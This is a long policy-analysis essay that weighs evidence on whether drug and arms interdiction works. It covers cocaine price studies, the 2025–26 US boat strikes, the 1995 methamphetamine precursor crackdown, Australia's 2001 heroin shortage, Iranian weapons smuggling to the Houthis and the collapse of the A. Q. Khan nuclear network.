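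The price series also had problems, because DEA agents don't buy a random sample of the country's cocaine, and a gram costs nearly four times as much in a small purchase as in a large one. If agents make 60 small purchases at $100 a gram and 40 large ones at $25, the median is $100. If they then make 40 small purchases and 60 large ones, the median drops to $25 even though no dealer has changed a price.

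The National Research Council also wanted to know how the IDA researchers had chosen their eight operations. A military historian had identified ten, and the researchers dropped two as not really major. If they had judged an operation's importance by what happened to prices afterwards, the match between operations and price rises would not show that the operations raised prices. Council members went to a classified briefing in December 1998 to ask about this but did not get an answer. Even by the study's own account, apart from the change in 1989, no price rise was large or lasted more than about a year.

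RAND's study fared only somewhat better. The National Academies praised it as a coherent way to think about the cocaine market, but found that plausible changes to its assumptions could reverse its main conclusions. *Enforcement or Treatment?* (1996), a journal version of the RAND model, however, calls treatment's advantage "very robust". The two judgements can be reconciled, because a model's builders can vary its numbers and keep getting the same ranking without testing its structure.

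How traffickers pass on costs is an important example. RAND's calculation uses the additive model. Under the multiplicative model, interdiction has a much larger effect for the same money. The IDA researchers believed that prices at different levels of the trade did move in proportion, as that model assumes, but the council saw clear signs of this only around the 1989 change.

Given these objections, the true cost of a 1 percent cut is unknown. Prices are still evidence against interdiction, because cocaine prices fell sixfold in the 1980s while enforcement increased rapidly.

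### From the Caribbean to Mexico, Colombia and Honduras

In the early 1980s, traffickers brought most Colombian cocaine across the Caribbean to southern Florida in small planes and boats. The federal government concentrated ships, radar and agents there from 1982. Colombian traffickers increasingly turned to Mexican smugglers, who already had people and routes for moving marijuana and heroin over the land border. By the 1990s, most US-bound cocaine was passing through Mexico. Many of the Mexican smugglers took payment in cocaine and built their own distribution businesses, so the change of route also created new and powerful trafficking organisations.

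Coca growing also shifted. Peru grew most of the world's coca in the early 1990s. Pilots flew coca base, a half-finished form of cocaine, from Peru to laboratories in Colombia along what officials called the air bridge. In 1995 Peru's air force began shooting down suspected drug planes. Traffic on the air bridge had not recovered by mid-1996, and American street prices rose for a time.

This is probably the best case for interdiction in the cocaine record, but the timing weakens it. The National Research Council notes that shipments had been declining for more than two years before the shootings began, and that the decline had sped up sharply about six months before they started. The price of Peruvian coca base had also dropped by then, which suggests buyers were already going elsewhere. American street prices returned to their previous level within about a year.

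Coca growing then moved to Colombia. According to US government estimates, Peru's coca fields shrank from about 115,000 hectares in 1995 to 34,000 in 2000, while Colombia's grew from about 51,000 to 136,000. Their combined area rose slightly, from 166,000 to 170,000 hectares. Pilots no longer had to fly base over the border, because farmers were growing the leaf much closer to the laboratories.

Traffickers landed more of their cocaine in Honduras and Guatemala and took it north by road after Mexico's government began its military campaign against them in late 2006. The State Department estimated in the early 2010s that about three-quarters of smuggling flights from South America landed first in Honduras. Enforcement in Mexico was only part of the reason. A coup in 2009 had also weakened the Honduran state, which made the country attractive to traffickers.

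In Europe, for example, traffickers shifted in 2024 from the big North Sea ports of Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany to smaller ones in France, Portugal and Spain. A UNODC official told a UN meeting that the risk of interdiction may be lower at the smaller ports (United Nations, 2026).

### Does interdiction spread the trade?

In *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (PNAS, 2019), Magliocca and colleagues tested a stronger claim about displacement. They suspected that interdiction was itself a cause of the trade's spread through Central America. Their agent-based model, NarcoLogic, simulates separate decision-makers who follow rules and react to one another.

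In the NarcoLogic model, traffickers move cocaine north through a network of possible stopping points. They weigh the profit from each route against its risk, and revise their estimate of the risk when a shipment gets through or is lost. Interdiction forces can't be everywhere, so they go where they expect, from experience, to seize the most. When losses make a route unattractive, traffickers try others. The forces eventually follow them, and the cycle starts again with the trade spread over more places.

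The simulated traffic resembled the movements in US government records in geography and timing. Magliocca and colleagues concluded that interdiction has made trafficking so widespread and hard to eradicate, and that more interdiction would push traffickers into additional areas. They note that the zone American forces try to watch grew from 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017.

This result is bleaker than RAND's. SOAR's smugglers had eleven routes, and a government with enough money could in principle cover them all. In NarcoLogic, smugglers use more routes as enforcement increases, so a fixed number of ships and aircraft is spread more thinly.

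The model's good match with the records doesn't show that interdiction was the main cause of the spread, however, because growing production or a weak government can also lead traffickers to open new routes. The records also come largely from the agencies that do the interdicting, which know most about the places they watch. The model is more convincing as a demonstration that interdiction alone could cause the observed spread than as a measurement of how much it did cause.

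### The boat strikes since September 2025

In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. Coast Guard crews normally stop such boats, arrest the people on board and keep the cargo as evidence. *Drug cartels adapt as US boat strikes fail to curb cocaine, fentanyl* (Oyer, 2026) reports that the strikes had killed 215 people by the end of June 2026. The Curaçao Chronicle's *U.S. Drug Boat Campaign Disrupts Routes but Fails to Stop Cocaine Flow* notes that the government has not always released detailed evidence about who the dead were.

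The strikes are an unusually severe test of whether personal risk can deter smugglers. President Trump has claimed that 98 percent of drug trafficking into the United States has stopped, according to Jezebel's *Trump Says “98%” of Drug Trafficking Into the U.S. Has Stopped*. A fall near that size would have caused a severe shortage and a steep price rise.

The Washington Post's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026) describes an internal DEA assessment that concluded the strikes had not reduced the amount of cocaine entering the country. Preliminary findings two months into the campaign had shown disrupted routes, higher cocaine prices and more drug-related violence. Prices later returned to their previous level, according to the version of the story in Inland News Today. Pentagon officials also told lawmakers in a closed briefing that the drug's purity had not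 fallen, which rules out the possibility that dilution was hiding a shortage. The DEA and the Pentagon both answer to the president who ordered the strikes, so they had little reason to understate the results.

Traffickers adapted by using larger boats and staying close to the coast, where American forces are less likely to fire. The Curaçao Chronicle reports that some also switched to aircraft. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that traffickers have always changed their tactics and that having to do so again shows the strikes are imposing "systemic friction". This is a much weaker claim than the president's. Friction should raise smugglers' costs, but any increase was too small or too brief to keep American prices up.

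A hypothetical example shows how the danger of death could have so little effect on the price. Suppose four men carry 1,000 kilograms of cocaine in a fast boat, and each demands an extra $250,000 for the risk of being killed. That adds $1,000 to the cost of each kilogram. Rydell and Everingham's figures imply that American users were paying about $125,000 a kilogram in the early 1990s, so the increase would be less than 1 percent of the retail price. The owner also loses the boat and the cocaine in a strike, but would lose them in an ordinary seizure too.

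Critics object to the campaign on moral, legal and practical grounds. *'Murdering People Has Failed'* (2026), published in October by the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports that critics regard the killings as murder and that cocaine is still abundant and cheap in the United States and Europe.

The strikes may also have made ordinary interdiction harder. Oyer reports that allied governments have balked at sharing intelligence with the United States. In the Coast Guard data from the 1980s, boarded vessels were three times as likely to be carrying drugs when there was prior intelligence. The Post's sources say that the campaign is also undermining traditional investigations. A strike can kill crew members whom prosecutors could have questioned and sink cargo they could have traced.

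## Methamphetamine in 1995 and Australian heroin in 2001

Decades of growing seizures failed to make cocaine scarce. The strongest evidence that enforcement can cause a shortage comes from methamphetamine, which ran short in the western United States in the second half of 1995, and heroin, which ran short across Australia in January 2001. The American market had largely recovered after 18 months, but heroin in Australia was still more expensive and more diluted six years later.

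### How American authorities cut off methamphetamine's ingredients

Methamphetamine is a synthetic stimulant made from a precursor chemical rather than a crop. In the 1990s the main precursors were ephedrine, an asthma medicine, and pseudoephedrine, a decongestant found in cold tablets. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013) that making either one takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. The DEA's *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990's* (1996) lists only China, India, Germany and the Czech Republic as major producers. Like advanced AI chips, the precursors came from a few legal manufacturers.

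Traffickers obtained precursor chemicals in two ways. First, Mexican organisations bought ephedrine powder abroad through brokers, and Swiss brokers alone supplied at least 70 tonnes between June 1993 and December 1994. American officials discovered the scale of this trade by luck in March 1994, when a flight schedule sent 3.4 tonnes of Mexico-bound ephedrine through Dallas. Customs officers there noticed that someone had removed the manufacturer's labels and painted over the broker's name. The DEA took its evidence to the exporting countries, which led to the seizure or cancellation of shipments totalling 19.7 tonnes by May 1995.

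Traffickers also bought tablets from American companies. A 1988 law regulated bulk ephedrine powder but exempted tablets, after lobbying by the companies that sold them. Clifton Pharmaceuticals, a tablet maker in Pennsylvania, supplied three mail-order firms that sold mainly to the West Coast, and police regularly found those firms' products in illegal laboratories. In May 1995 undercover agents paid Clifton $180,000 for 20 million pseudoephedrine tablets, then searched the plant and seized 25 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine.

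The DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States* reports seizures from three such companies between May and December 1995. One manufacturer had bought about 191 tonnes of the two chemicals in the previous 17 months, and most of it went to traffickers. At that rate, the 25 tonnes seized was little more than two months' supply, so closing the sales channel probably mattered more than seizing the stock.

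### The shortage and its measurement

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked the methamphetamine market before and after the intervention.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | complete within 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90 to 20 percent | nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% | nearly complete within 18 months |
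| Admissions for drug treatment | −35% | nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | nearly complete within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 percent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

Hospital admissions took much longer to recover than the price, so the drug was probably still scarce after the first four months. Dilution may explain the difference, because it raises the real price.

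Emergency-room figures published by Santa Cruz County (1998) also point to a shortage. Methamphetamine cases more than tripled between 1991 and 1994, kept rising in the first half of 1995, and fell in the second half. Local epidemiologists reported shortages in San Diego, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

A higher price combined with lower use indicates a fall in supply, because a fall in demand would have lowered the price. The cause of the fall is harder to identify, because the raids on tablet companies came just as foreign governments were cutting off ephedrine powder. Gene Haislip, who ran the DEA's chemical controls, gave much of the credit to the foreign campaign in an interview for Frontline's *The Meth Epidemic*. The raids and the foreign campaign were both enforcement against precursors, so the episode is still evidence for enforcement, but nobody can attribute the whole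 effect to one raid.

### New chemicals and Mexican imports

Methamphetamine makers had evaded precursor controls before. In 1980 the government restricted P2P, their main precursor at the time. The makers first produced P2P from other chemicals, then switched to ephedrine. Within a month of the 1988 law covering ephedrine powder, police found ephedrine tablets in an illegal laboratory. A law that took effect in 1994 covered ephedrine tablets, so traffickers bought pseudoephedrine tablets, which were still exempt. By January 1996, the DEA knew of several mail-order distributors that were sending massive quantities of these tablets to the West Coast every week.

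If laboratories could find the ingredients, they could also pay twenty times Clifton's price and still make money. Clifton's price for the 20 million tablets works out to about $150 per kilogram of pseudoephedrine. Traffickers were paying about $1,800 a kilogram for ephedrine powder in mid-1995, and $2,400 to $3,200 by January 1996. If a laboratory paid the highest price and got only half a kilogram of methamphetamine from each kilogram of ephedrine, its ephedrine cost $6,400 per kilogram of the drug. Methamphetamine was selling in California for up to $12,000 a pound, or about $26,500 a kilogram.

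Congress tightened the rules again in 1996 and 2000, but both laws exempted tablets in blister packs. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines, for example by limiting how much each customer could buy and requiring shops to keep the packets behind the counter. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare changes in states that had adopted the restrictions with changes in states that had not yet. They estimate that the restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent and domestic production by about 25 percent.

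However, they found no rise in the drug's purity-adjusted price, and no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. Users apparently switched to methamphetamine from outside their states, and the DEA reported rising imports from Mexico around that time. The restrictions did reduce the number of dangerous, polluting laboratories.

Methamphetamine is now much cheaper than in the 1990s. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, analysed prices that police agencies reported in 2024 and 2025. Sales of one pound averaged $3.90 a gram, or about $1,770 a pound, while a single gram cost about $46. In early 1996, a pound could fetch $12,000 in California. Comparing the pound prices exaggerates the fall because the 1996 figure is the top of a range, but also understates it because neither figure is adjusted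 for inflation.

In a federal sample of criminal cases, methamphetamine averaged 91 percent purity from street dealers and 95 percent from high-level suppliers. But a drug-checking service in Los Angeles measured an average purity of 58 percent in 68 samples from 2023 and 2024, so users may be getting a weaker product. Caulkins suggests that the city may be unusual, or that dealers dilute the drug at the last step before it reaches users.

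### Australia's heroin shortage

Heroin was cheap and plentiful in Australia in the late 1990s. In New South Wales, which has the country's largest heroin market, the price was at a historic low and street purity reached 60 percent (Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues, 2005, *Evaluating explanations of the Australian 'heroin shortage'*). In 1999, 1,116 Australians aged 15 to 54 died of opioid overdoses.

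Heroin supply dropped throughout Australia within a few weeks in January 2001. The price rose and street purity fell steeply. Users said that getting heroin took a median of 80 minutes longer than in December, and in April 71 percent of those interviewed still found it harder to get.

Opioid deaths in the same age group fell to 386 in 2001. Some of that fall may have come before the shortage, because deaths had peaked in 1999. But fatal and non-fatal overdoses in New South Wales dropped abruptly by 67 percent in 2001, according to the Beckley Foundation's *The Australian "Heroin Shortage" Six Years On* (2007). National opioid deaths then stayed near the 2001 level for at least four years.

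People who injected drugs used heroin less often and other drugs more, especially cocaine in New South Wales and amphetamines and sedatives in Victoria. Some of them took greater risks when injecting, but researchers found at most a small increase in deaths from other drugs. New South Wales also had a brief rise in violent property crime.

Regular users could eventually find heroin again, but it cost more and was less pure than in the 1990s. The researchers Paul Dietze and John Fitzgerald argued that the late 1990s had been a "glut", so the shortage might be better understood as a return to normal. They did not dispute that supply had fallen sharply.

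*The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) tested the glut argument on 17 measures of the New South Wales market. It used principal component analysis, which summarises many data series as a few patterns. The strongest pattern separated the months before January 2001 from those after it and explained 47 percent of the variation. A second pattern, which matched the peak of the glut, explained 8 percent.

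This is good evidence of a sudden break. The researchers also concluded that the glut and the shortage were independent events, because the two patterns were uncorrelated. That doesn't follow, since the method always produces uncorrelated patterns. If a few traffickers created the glut, their withdrawal could also have ended it.

### Did police cause it?

To find the cause, Degenhardt and colleagues interviewed police and customs officials in Australia and Thailand and read classified documents. They concluded that several causes had probably combined, and that police work against large importers was one of them. Peter Reuter, whose earlier research had found little benefit from cocaine interdiction, was a co-author.

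According to these officials, six Southeast Asian suppliers dominated the trade to Australia in the late 1990s. They relied on sea cargo and on middlemen who connected Asian financiers with Australian distributors. The government increased funding for the federal police and customs in 1998. Seizures of about a tonne in 1998–99 reportedly led the three smaller suppliers to quit. Police seized a similar amount in 1999–2000 and arrested important middlemen, and the three largest suppliers reportedly began sending their heroin elsewhere. By the end of 2000, high-level Australian distributors were looking for new sources in Asia.

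These losses were unusually heavy. Heroin seized on its way to Australia in 2000 equaled perhaps 30 percent of a year's consumption, whereas studies that found no effect from routine seizures had looked at losses of around 10 percent.

The lost heroin alone probably didn't make the trade unprofitable. In 2000, heroin bought in Hong Kong for A$20,000 sold in New South Wales for about A$100,000, so an importer could lose at most 80 percent of shipments and still break even. An importer who lost 30 percent would still have taken in A$70,000 on average for each A$20,000 spent on heroin. Arrests are a more plausible deterrent, because they increased importers' personal risk and removed people they depended on.

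Other explanations for Australia's shortage involve changes in Asia. Dobkin and colleagues attribute it to the Taliban's July 2000 ban on opium growing, which cut Afghan production by 94 percent. But nearly all of Australia's heroin came from Myanmar, and the countries that Afghanistan supplied had no similar shortage at the time.

Opium production in Myanmar had also fallen between 1996 and 1999 because of drought and government action against growers. Degenhardt and colleagues thought this decline made seized heroin harder to replace. They doubted that it was the main cause of the Australian shortage, because Canada and Hong Kong bought heroin from the same region and did not run short in early 2001.

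They found other theories even weaker. Asian producers were making more methamphetamine, but they needed their laboratories for heroin for only about a month a year, so they could make both. A deliberate cut in supply to raise prices would have required every major trafficker to resist selling more.

The comparison with Canada later became less clear. In 2006 Evan Wood and other Canadian researchers reported that heroin seizures and overdoses had fallen in Vancouver in 2001 and 2002, which suggested that a decline in Asian supply had affected both countries. The Beckley Foundation paper, whose authors included Degenhardt, replied that Vancouver's decline was smaller and more gradual than Australia's and came almost a year later. It calculated that if Vancouver's decline measured the effect of lower Asian production, lower production could explain at most half of the fall in Australian deaths.

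That reply leaves a large role for Asian supply, but production that had been falling for years doesn't readily explain a nationwide shortage that began within a few weeks. The withdrawal of a few importers who supplied the whole country readily explains it, though most of the evidence for that withdrawal comes from police and customs officials, who had an interest in taking credit for it. Enforcement probably caused a substantial part of the shortage, but nobody has established how much.

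### What decided the speed of recovery

In both cases a few suppliers handled most of the supply. Dobkin and Nicosia, whom Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the 1995 result to the "highly concentrated" supply of precursors. They warn that the success may be difficult to repeat with heroin or cocaine, whose sources are less centralised. Australia's heroin supply was still vulnerable because a few importers controlled its route into the country.

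The disruptions were also larger and more sudden than the losses traffickers normally allow for. Methamphetamine makers lost several sources of precursors within about a year, and Australian distributors lost their main importers.

The methamphetamine market recovered faster than the heroin market, mainly because ephedrine was easier to replace than experienced heroin importers. Pseudoephedrine could replace ephedrine, other companies already sold it legally, and laboratories could pay almost any price for it. A new heroin importer needed trusted contacts in both Asia and Australia and had to know how to hide large shipments. Degenhardt and colleagues argue that any successor to an experienced trafficker faces higher costs.

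Couriers and small, inexperienced groups brought heroin into Australia after 2001, but they supplied less of it, and less regularly. The researchers thought large shipments were unlikely to return while the risk of interception stayed high. The long shortage may also have reduced later demand, because fewer people started using heroin while it was scarce.

Other markets fit the same explanation. Colombian traffickers made counterfeit Quaaludes, a sedative, from methaqualone powder produced in Hungary, Germany, Austria and China. Haislip told Frontline that the DEA persuaded each source country to stop the flow, and that the trade never recovered. Haislip ran that campaign, so he is not a neutral judge, but the traffickers had no other source of the powder.

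Recovery was much quicker when the suppliers were unharmed. American users interviewed for *The Drug Sellers Were Better Organized than the Government* described a severe methamphetamine shortage when the Mexican border closed early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One user paid $400 for an ounce but had no trouble finding the drug once restrictions eased. The laboratories and buyers were still there, and traffickers only had to get the drug across the border again.

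## Iranian arms for the Houthis and the A. Q. Khan nuclear network

Heroin stayed scarce in Australia for years because experienced importers were hard to replace. How easily smugglers can be replaced also matters in the weapons trade. Iran has kept the Houthis, an armed movement that rules north-western Yemen, supplied with missiles and drones despite more than ten years of embargo and naval patrols. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold nuclear equipment through a private network that collapsed within months of a single seizure in October 2003.

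### The embargo and who enforces it

The Houthis captured Yemen's capital in 2014, and in April 2015 the UN Security Council barred all states from supplying them with arms. The embargo has no expiry date. The Council reaffirmed it in November 2026 and added two experts to the four-member panel that monitors it, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026).

The embargo doesn't provide for inspections on the high seas, a gap that the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) describes as worth closing. The panel depends on governments that may not want to help. It sent 87 letters asking for information and had received no reply to 55 by its deadline. It had no arms expert when it wrote the report, because the UN had not yet filled the post.

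At sea, Western navies look mainly for dhows, the wooden cargo boats that carry weapons from Iran. The United States Institute of Peace's *Houthi Explainer* lists at least 19 shipments that the United States and its allies intercepted between 2015 and 2025. UN inspectors in Djibouti check larger ships bound for Houthi ports, but they have no power to stop a ship that refuses inspection. At least five large cargo ships sailed directly from Iran to Houthi ports without inspection between October 2023 and May 2024, according to the Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, the most detailed study of the trade. On land, enforcement falls to Yemeni soldiers and customs officers, who sometimes go unpaid for months.

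### What they have seized

The UN panel and the Century Foundation describe these seizures, among many others:

| Date | Place | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | South-western Yemen | 1.5 million landmine detonators |
| January 2024 | Boat off eastern Somalia | Missile parts, including five ballistic missile motors |
| November 2024 | Container from China, at Aden | Ship-tracking receivers and radio analysers among school supplies |
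| January 2025 | Bab al-Mandeb strait | Explosives and detonators shipped through Djibouti |
| May 2025 | Ship inspected in Djibouti | Drones, drone kits and antennas from China |
| June 2025 | Dhow from Djibouti, in the Red Sea | 750 tons of missiles, drone engines, seeker heads and other materiel |
| July 2025 | Containers from Shanghai, at Aden | Carbon-fibre fabric, sensor connectors and a thermal camera |

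The June 2025 cargo was the largest Iranian arms shipment to the Houthis on record. It included at least six Ghadir anti-ship missiles, more than fifty of the seeker heads that guide missiles to their targets, and parts for the anti-aircraft missile the Houthis have used against American Reaper drones.

On 6 August 2025, officials at Aden also seized drones, jet propulsion systems and control components bound for the Houthi port of Hodeidah, according to CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. In October the Southern Transitional Council, a separatist faction, said it had found 58 containers of drones and components there, weighing 2,500 tons, as reported in The Maritime Executive's *Massive Houthi Drone Seizure Reported in Aden by Yemeni Opposition Faction*.

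Seizures continued in 2026. On 30 June the Southern Giants Forces, who fight the Houthis, announced that they had stopped a boat carrying equipment for making drones and explosive boats (South24 Center, *Southern Giants Forces Seize Houthi-Bound Drone Equipment in Bab Al-Mandab*, 2026). Khabar Agency's *Yemeni National Resistance Forces Intercept Iranian Military Shipment Bound for Houthis* (2026) reports that in August another anti-Houthi force caught a vessel carrying military electronics in the Red Sea. In October officials in Shabwa province seized weapons on their way inland from the coast, according to Mostafa's *Yemeni forces intercept Houthi weapons being smuggled from coast* (2026). Most of these accounts come from the forces that made the seizures, which rely on foreign backers and gain from looking effective.

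None of this stopped the Houthis from growing stronger. In September 2026 they advanced rapidly and took control of the Bab al-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026).

### From whole missiles to parts

In 2015 and 2016 foreign suppliers often sent the Houthis complete or partly built weapons. By 2018 they were more often sending valuable parts for weapons that the Houthis assembled themselves, according to UN findings summarised in EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly* (2026).

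The Century Foundation's researchers found the same change in a database of almost 140 interdictions. Components and raw materials made up about 35 percent of recorded interdictions in 2020 and more than 80 percent of seized items in 2024 and 2025. Iran was the largest identified source of items seized between 2015 and 2018, supplying 37.5 percent, while China supplied 5 percent. Between 2021 and 2025, China supplied 35 percent and Iran 21 percent.

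These figures exaggerate the change if inspectors have become better at catching parts than missiles, which is likely because many recent seizures took place at Aden's container port, which handles a lot of Chinese cargo. But other evidence also suggests a change. UN investigators noticed cruder workmanship in missiles and drones built in Yemen, and satellite images show more light at night around suspected weapons plants since 2020.

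Parts are harder to intercept than missiles because many have civilian uses. Customs officers at Aden often can't tell a drone component from ordinary electronics. Many such components are sold openly around the world, like those in the Russian weapons used in Ukraine. Bulk chemicals are also hard to police. Two alleged front companies in Djibouti brought an estimated 7,500 to 8,500 tons of ammonium nitrate and other chemicals to the region between 2023 and 2025, then shipped them to Houthi territory in small vessels. That is at least ten times the weight of the record cargo of June 2025.

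The Houthis still need Iran for their best weapons. They make missile bodies, fuel and explosives but import guidance systems and motors, and all their advanced weapons follow Iranian designs. They may be trying to reduce this dependence. In October 2026 Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, reported finding seven components for a type of Iranian medium-range ballistic missile among goods seized at Aden. The organisation took the components as evidence of an effort to produce such missiles.

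### New routes and transit countries

The smugglers have changed routes repeatedly. In the war's early years, Iranian-led crews passed their cargo to Somali boats at sea. Later, Yemeni sailors trained in Iran brought some shipments the whole way. Djibouti became a major transit point for chemicals and weapons, and the UN panel found that smugglers were using Somalia more. Yemeni officials believe a newer route runs through Sudan and Eritrea, but the Century Foundation found no firm proof.

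According to the UN panel, land crossings are now reportedly the main route. Traffickers hide drone controllers and navigation devices in trucks that enter Yemen from Oman. Omani authorities deny that their border is lax and point to their patrols, cameras and X-ray machines. The Century Foundation still considers shipments by sea from Iran the busiest and most important channel. The two accounts could both be right about different goods, because a guidance unit is much easier to hide in a truck than an anti-ship missile, but neither source has a count of the shipments that got through.

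Enforcement on land worked for a time at al-Abr, a desert junction that smugglers from Oman can't easily avoid. Officers there watched for suspicious vehicles and warned colleagues in neighbouring Marib, who had the men to stop them. This led to several large seizures of drone and missile parts. Between 2020 and 2022 the government and its Saudi backers replaced the experienced officers for political reasons, and soldiers went unpaid for up to six months at a time. Tribal leaders now call to demand the release of captured smugglers, and the officers need those leaders' help against al-Qaeda.

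Seizures at Aden rose partly because ships were avoiding the Houthi-held port of Hodeidah. Israeli air strikes had damaged that port, and an American terrorist designation of the Houthis had scared shipping companies away from it. Ships carried 1.27 million tons of cargo to Aden in the first half of 2025, up from 0.92 million a year earlier. Some of the contraband wasn't hidden, because the senders had expected it to land in Houthi territory. So inspectors could search a larger share of goods, at least for a while, even though they had not become more skilled.

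### How much gets stopped

Nobody knows the seizure rate, because nobody knows how much arrives. But some comparisons give a rough idea of it.

Missile motors are large, heavy and difficult to make in Yemen, so nearly all must come from abroad. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, yet the five motors from January 2024 are the only ones anyone has intercepted. If smugglers delivered just 200 motors, the seizure rate would be about 2 percent. The rate would be higher if many of the missiles came from the Yemeni army's old stocks, which the Houthis used in the first years of the war, and lower if the Houthis have more missiles in storage.

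The crew of the dhow caught in June 2025 reportedly said that it had made the same trip twelve times in the previous eighteen months. If so, enforcement stopped one trip in thirteen, or about 8 percent. This probably overstates the rate for all such boats, because only crews that are caught get questioned. Researchers also got the claim through the officials who made the seizure, and the earlier cargoes may have been smaller or harmless.

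Even large seizures have not left the Houthis short of rifles. Naval forces have seized 40,000 to 50,000 rifles, rocket launchers and other weapons since 2015, but the Houthis reportedly have so many guns that they sell some in Somalia at a profit.

The Century Foundation nevertheless thinks that patrols at sea have had some effect. Smugglers seem to use the riskiest sea routes only for goods that are hard to send by simpler means. The Houthis also paused their attacks on shipping several times in 2024, for between a week and eleven days, very likely because they ran out of weapons, according to the researchers. The pauses could have had other causes, and even an eleven-day shortage would be brief.

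A typical seizure of small arms at sea costs Iran about $1 million. The Houthis have shot down as many as 25 American Reaper drones, worth more than $750 million in total. A sponsor that can inflict such losses on an enemy has little reason to stop sending weapons when it loses a boat. The break-even loss rate doesn't apply in the usual way because Iran isn't trying to earn back its costs from a buyer.

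### What share prices reveal about embargo breaking

Seizures reveal little about sellers who never get caught. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2009; published in a journal in 2010), DellaVigna and La Ferrara used the stock market to look for these sellers. They reasoned that some investors know, or can guess, which arms makers are breaking an embargo.

They studied eight countries that were under UN arms embargoes at some point between 1990 and 2005, including Angola, Liberia, Sudan and Yugoslavia. They identified 18 unexpected events in these countries that made a war more or less intense while an embargo was in force. They measured the abnormal returns of 153 arms companies over the three days around each event. An abnormal return is the part of a share's rise or fall that general market movements don't explain.

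When an event intensifies a war, shares in a company that obeys the embargo should fall slightly, because the company still sells nothing and must wait longer before it can sell legally again. Shares in a company that sells illegally should rise, because it gains from the extra demand.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara couldn't observe which companies were breaking the law, so they compared companies based in high-corruption and low-corruption countries. After events that intensified a war, shares fell by 0.4 percentage points in the low-corruption group and rose by more than 1 point in the high-corruption group. The pattern held in 13 of the 18 events. It was absent for 14 similar events when no embargo was in force, which counts against the simpler explanation that some companies benefit more from any war.

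The researchers estimate that breaking an embargo earned a typical company in the high-corruption group $1 million to $3 million a year, which implies hundreds of millions of dollars a year per conflict for the whole industry. They assume that only a limited number of companies are willing and able to break an embargo, so newcomers don't compete the profit away.

The study is also evidence that embargoes partly work. If every company could ignore them, news that makes peace less likely wouldn't hurt the shares of law-abiding ones. But the study doesn't measure how much trade an embargo prevents. Its results are averages that don't prove any one company guilty, and they may reflect sales to middlemen as well as direct sales to a country at war. The method also can't detect weapons from a government's own factories, so it would miss most of what Iran sends to Yemen.

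### Khan's workshops and customers

Khan sold gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. A plant that makes bomb material needs thousands of centrifuges, each with many precisely made parts. The spinning rotor is the hardest part to make.

In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan, where he led the programme that enriched uranium for its nuclear weapons. He later used the same contacts to sell centrifuges abroad. His network offered the P-1, an early Pakistani model, and the more advanced P-2, which has a rotor of very strong steel.

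Iran was the Khan network's first known customer. It received drawings and sample parts after a 1987 deal in Dubai, and parts for about 500 used P-1 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. North Korea received nearly two dozen P-1s and P-2s, according to the memoirs of Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf.

Libya wanted a complete plant and ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Pakistan's own laboratories could not supply that many discreetly, so the network divided the work among private workshops. A factory in Malaysia made about 25,000 parts of 14 types and later said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Companies in Turkey supplied motors and electronics. A South African workshop built the pipework to feed gas to the centrifuges.

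Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, ran the network's front companies. Most workshops made only a few parts and could present each order as ordinary engineering work. A handful of European engineers, who knew how the parts fitted together, dealt with the workshops and checked quality. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, supervised production in Malaysia.

### Watching the network, then stopping a ship

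Dutch officials suspected Khan as early as 1975. Western governments spent the next two decades mainly watching what he bought for Pakistan, and were slow to learn that he was also selling. Britain's Butler Review of intelligence (2004) describes how knowledge of his sales improved. By 2000 British analysts believed Khan was supplying a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By 2002 they knew the network was operating from Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia. The CIA had sources inside the network, and Tinner later said he had been one of them.

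Waiting let the agencies identify more workshops and customers. An early raid on one front company might have led the others to hide better. But Libya kept receiving equipment in the meantime, and in late 2001 or early 2002 it also received documents for a nuclear weapon design.

The agencies acted in the autumn of 2003. The Malaysian factory had shipped parts to Dubai in August, where the network loaded them onto the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya. After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, American officials asked the German government for help, and the owner agreed to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto. In early October, officials there removed five containers that were labelled as used machine parts but held thousands of centrifuge components.

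The seizure required no boarding party or search at sea. Intelligence had told the officials which ship and cargo to look for. Even so, they missed one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya and came to inspectors' attention in March 2004.

### What collapsed and what survived

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear programme. The seizure's role in that decision is disputed. Libya had approached Britain in March, seven months before the ship reached Taranto, because it wanted an end to sanctions and isolation. But the captured parts made the programme impossible to deny, and Libya let inspectors in soon afterwards.

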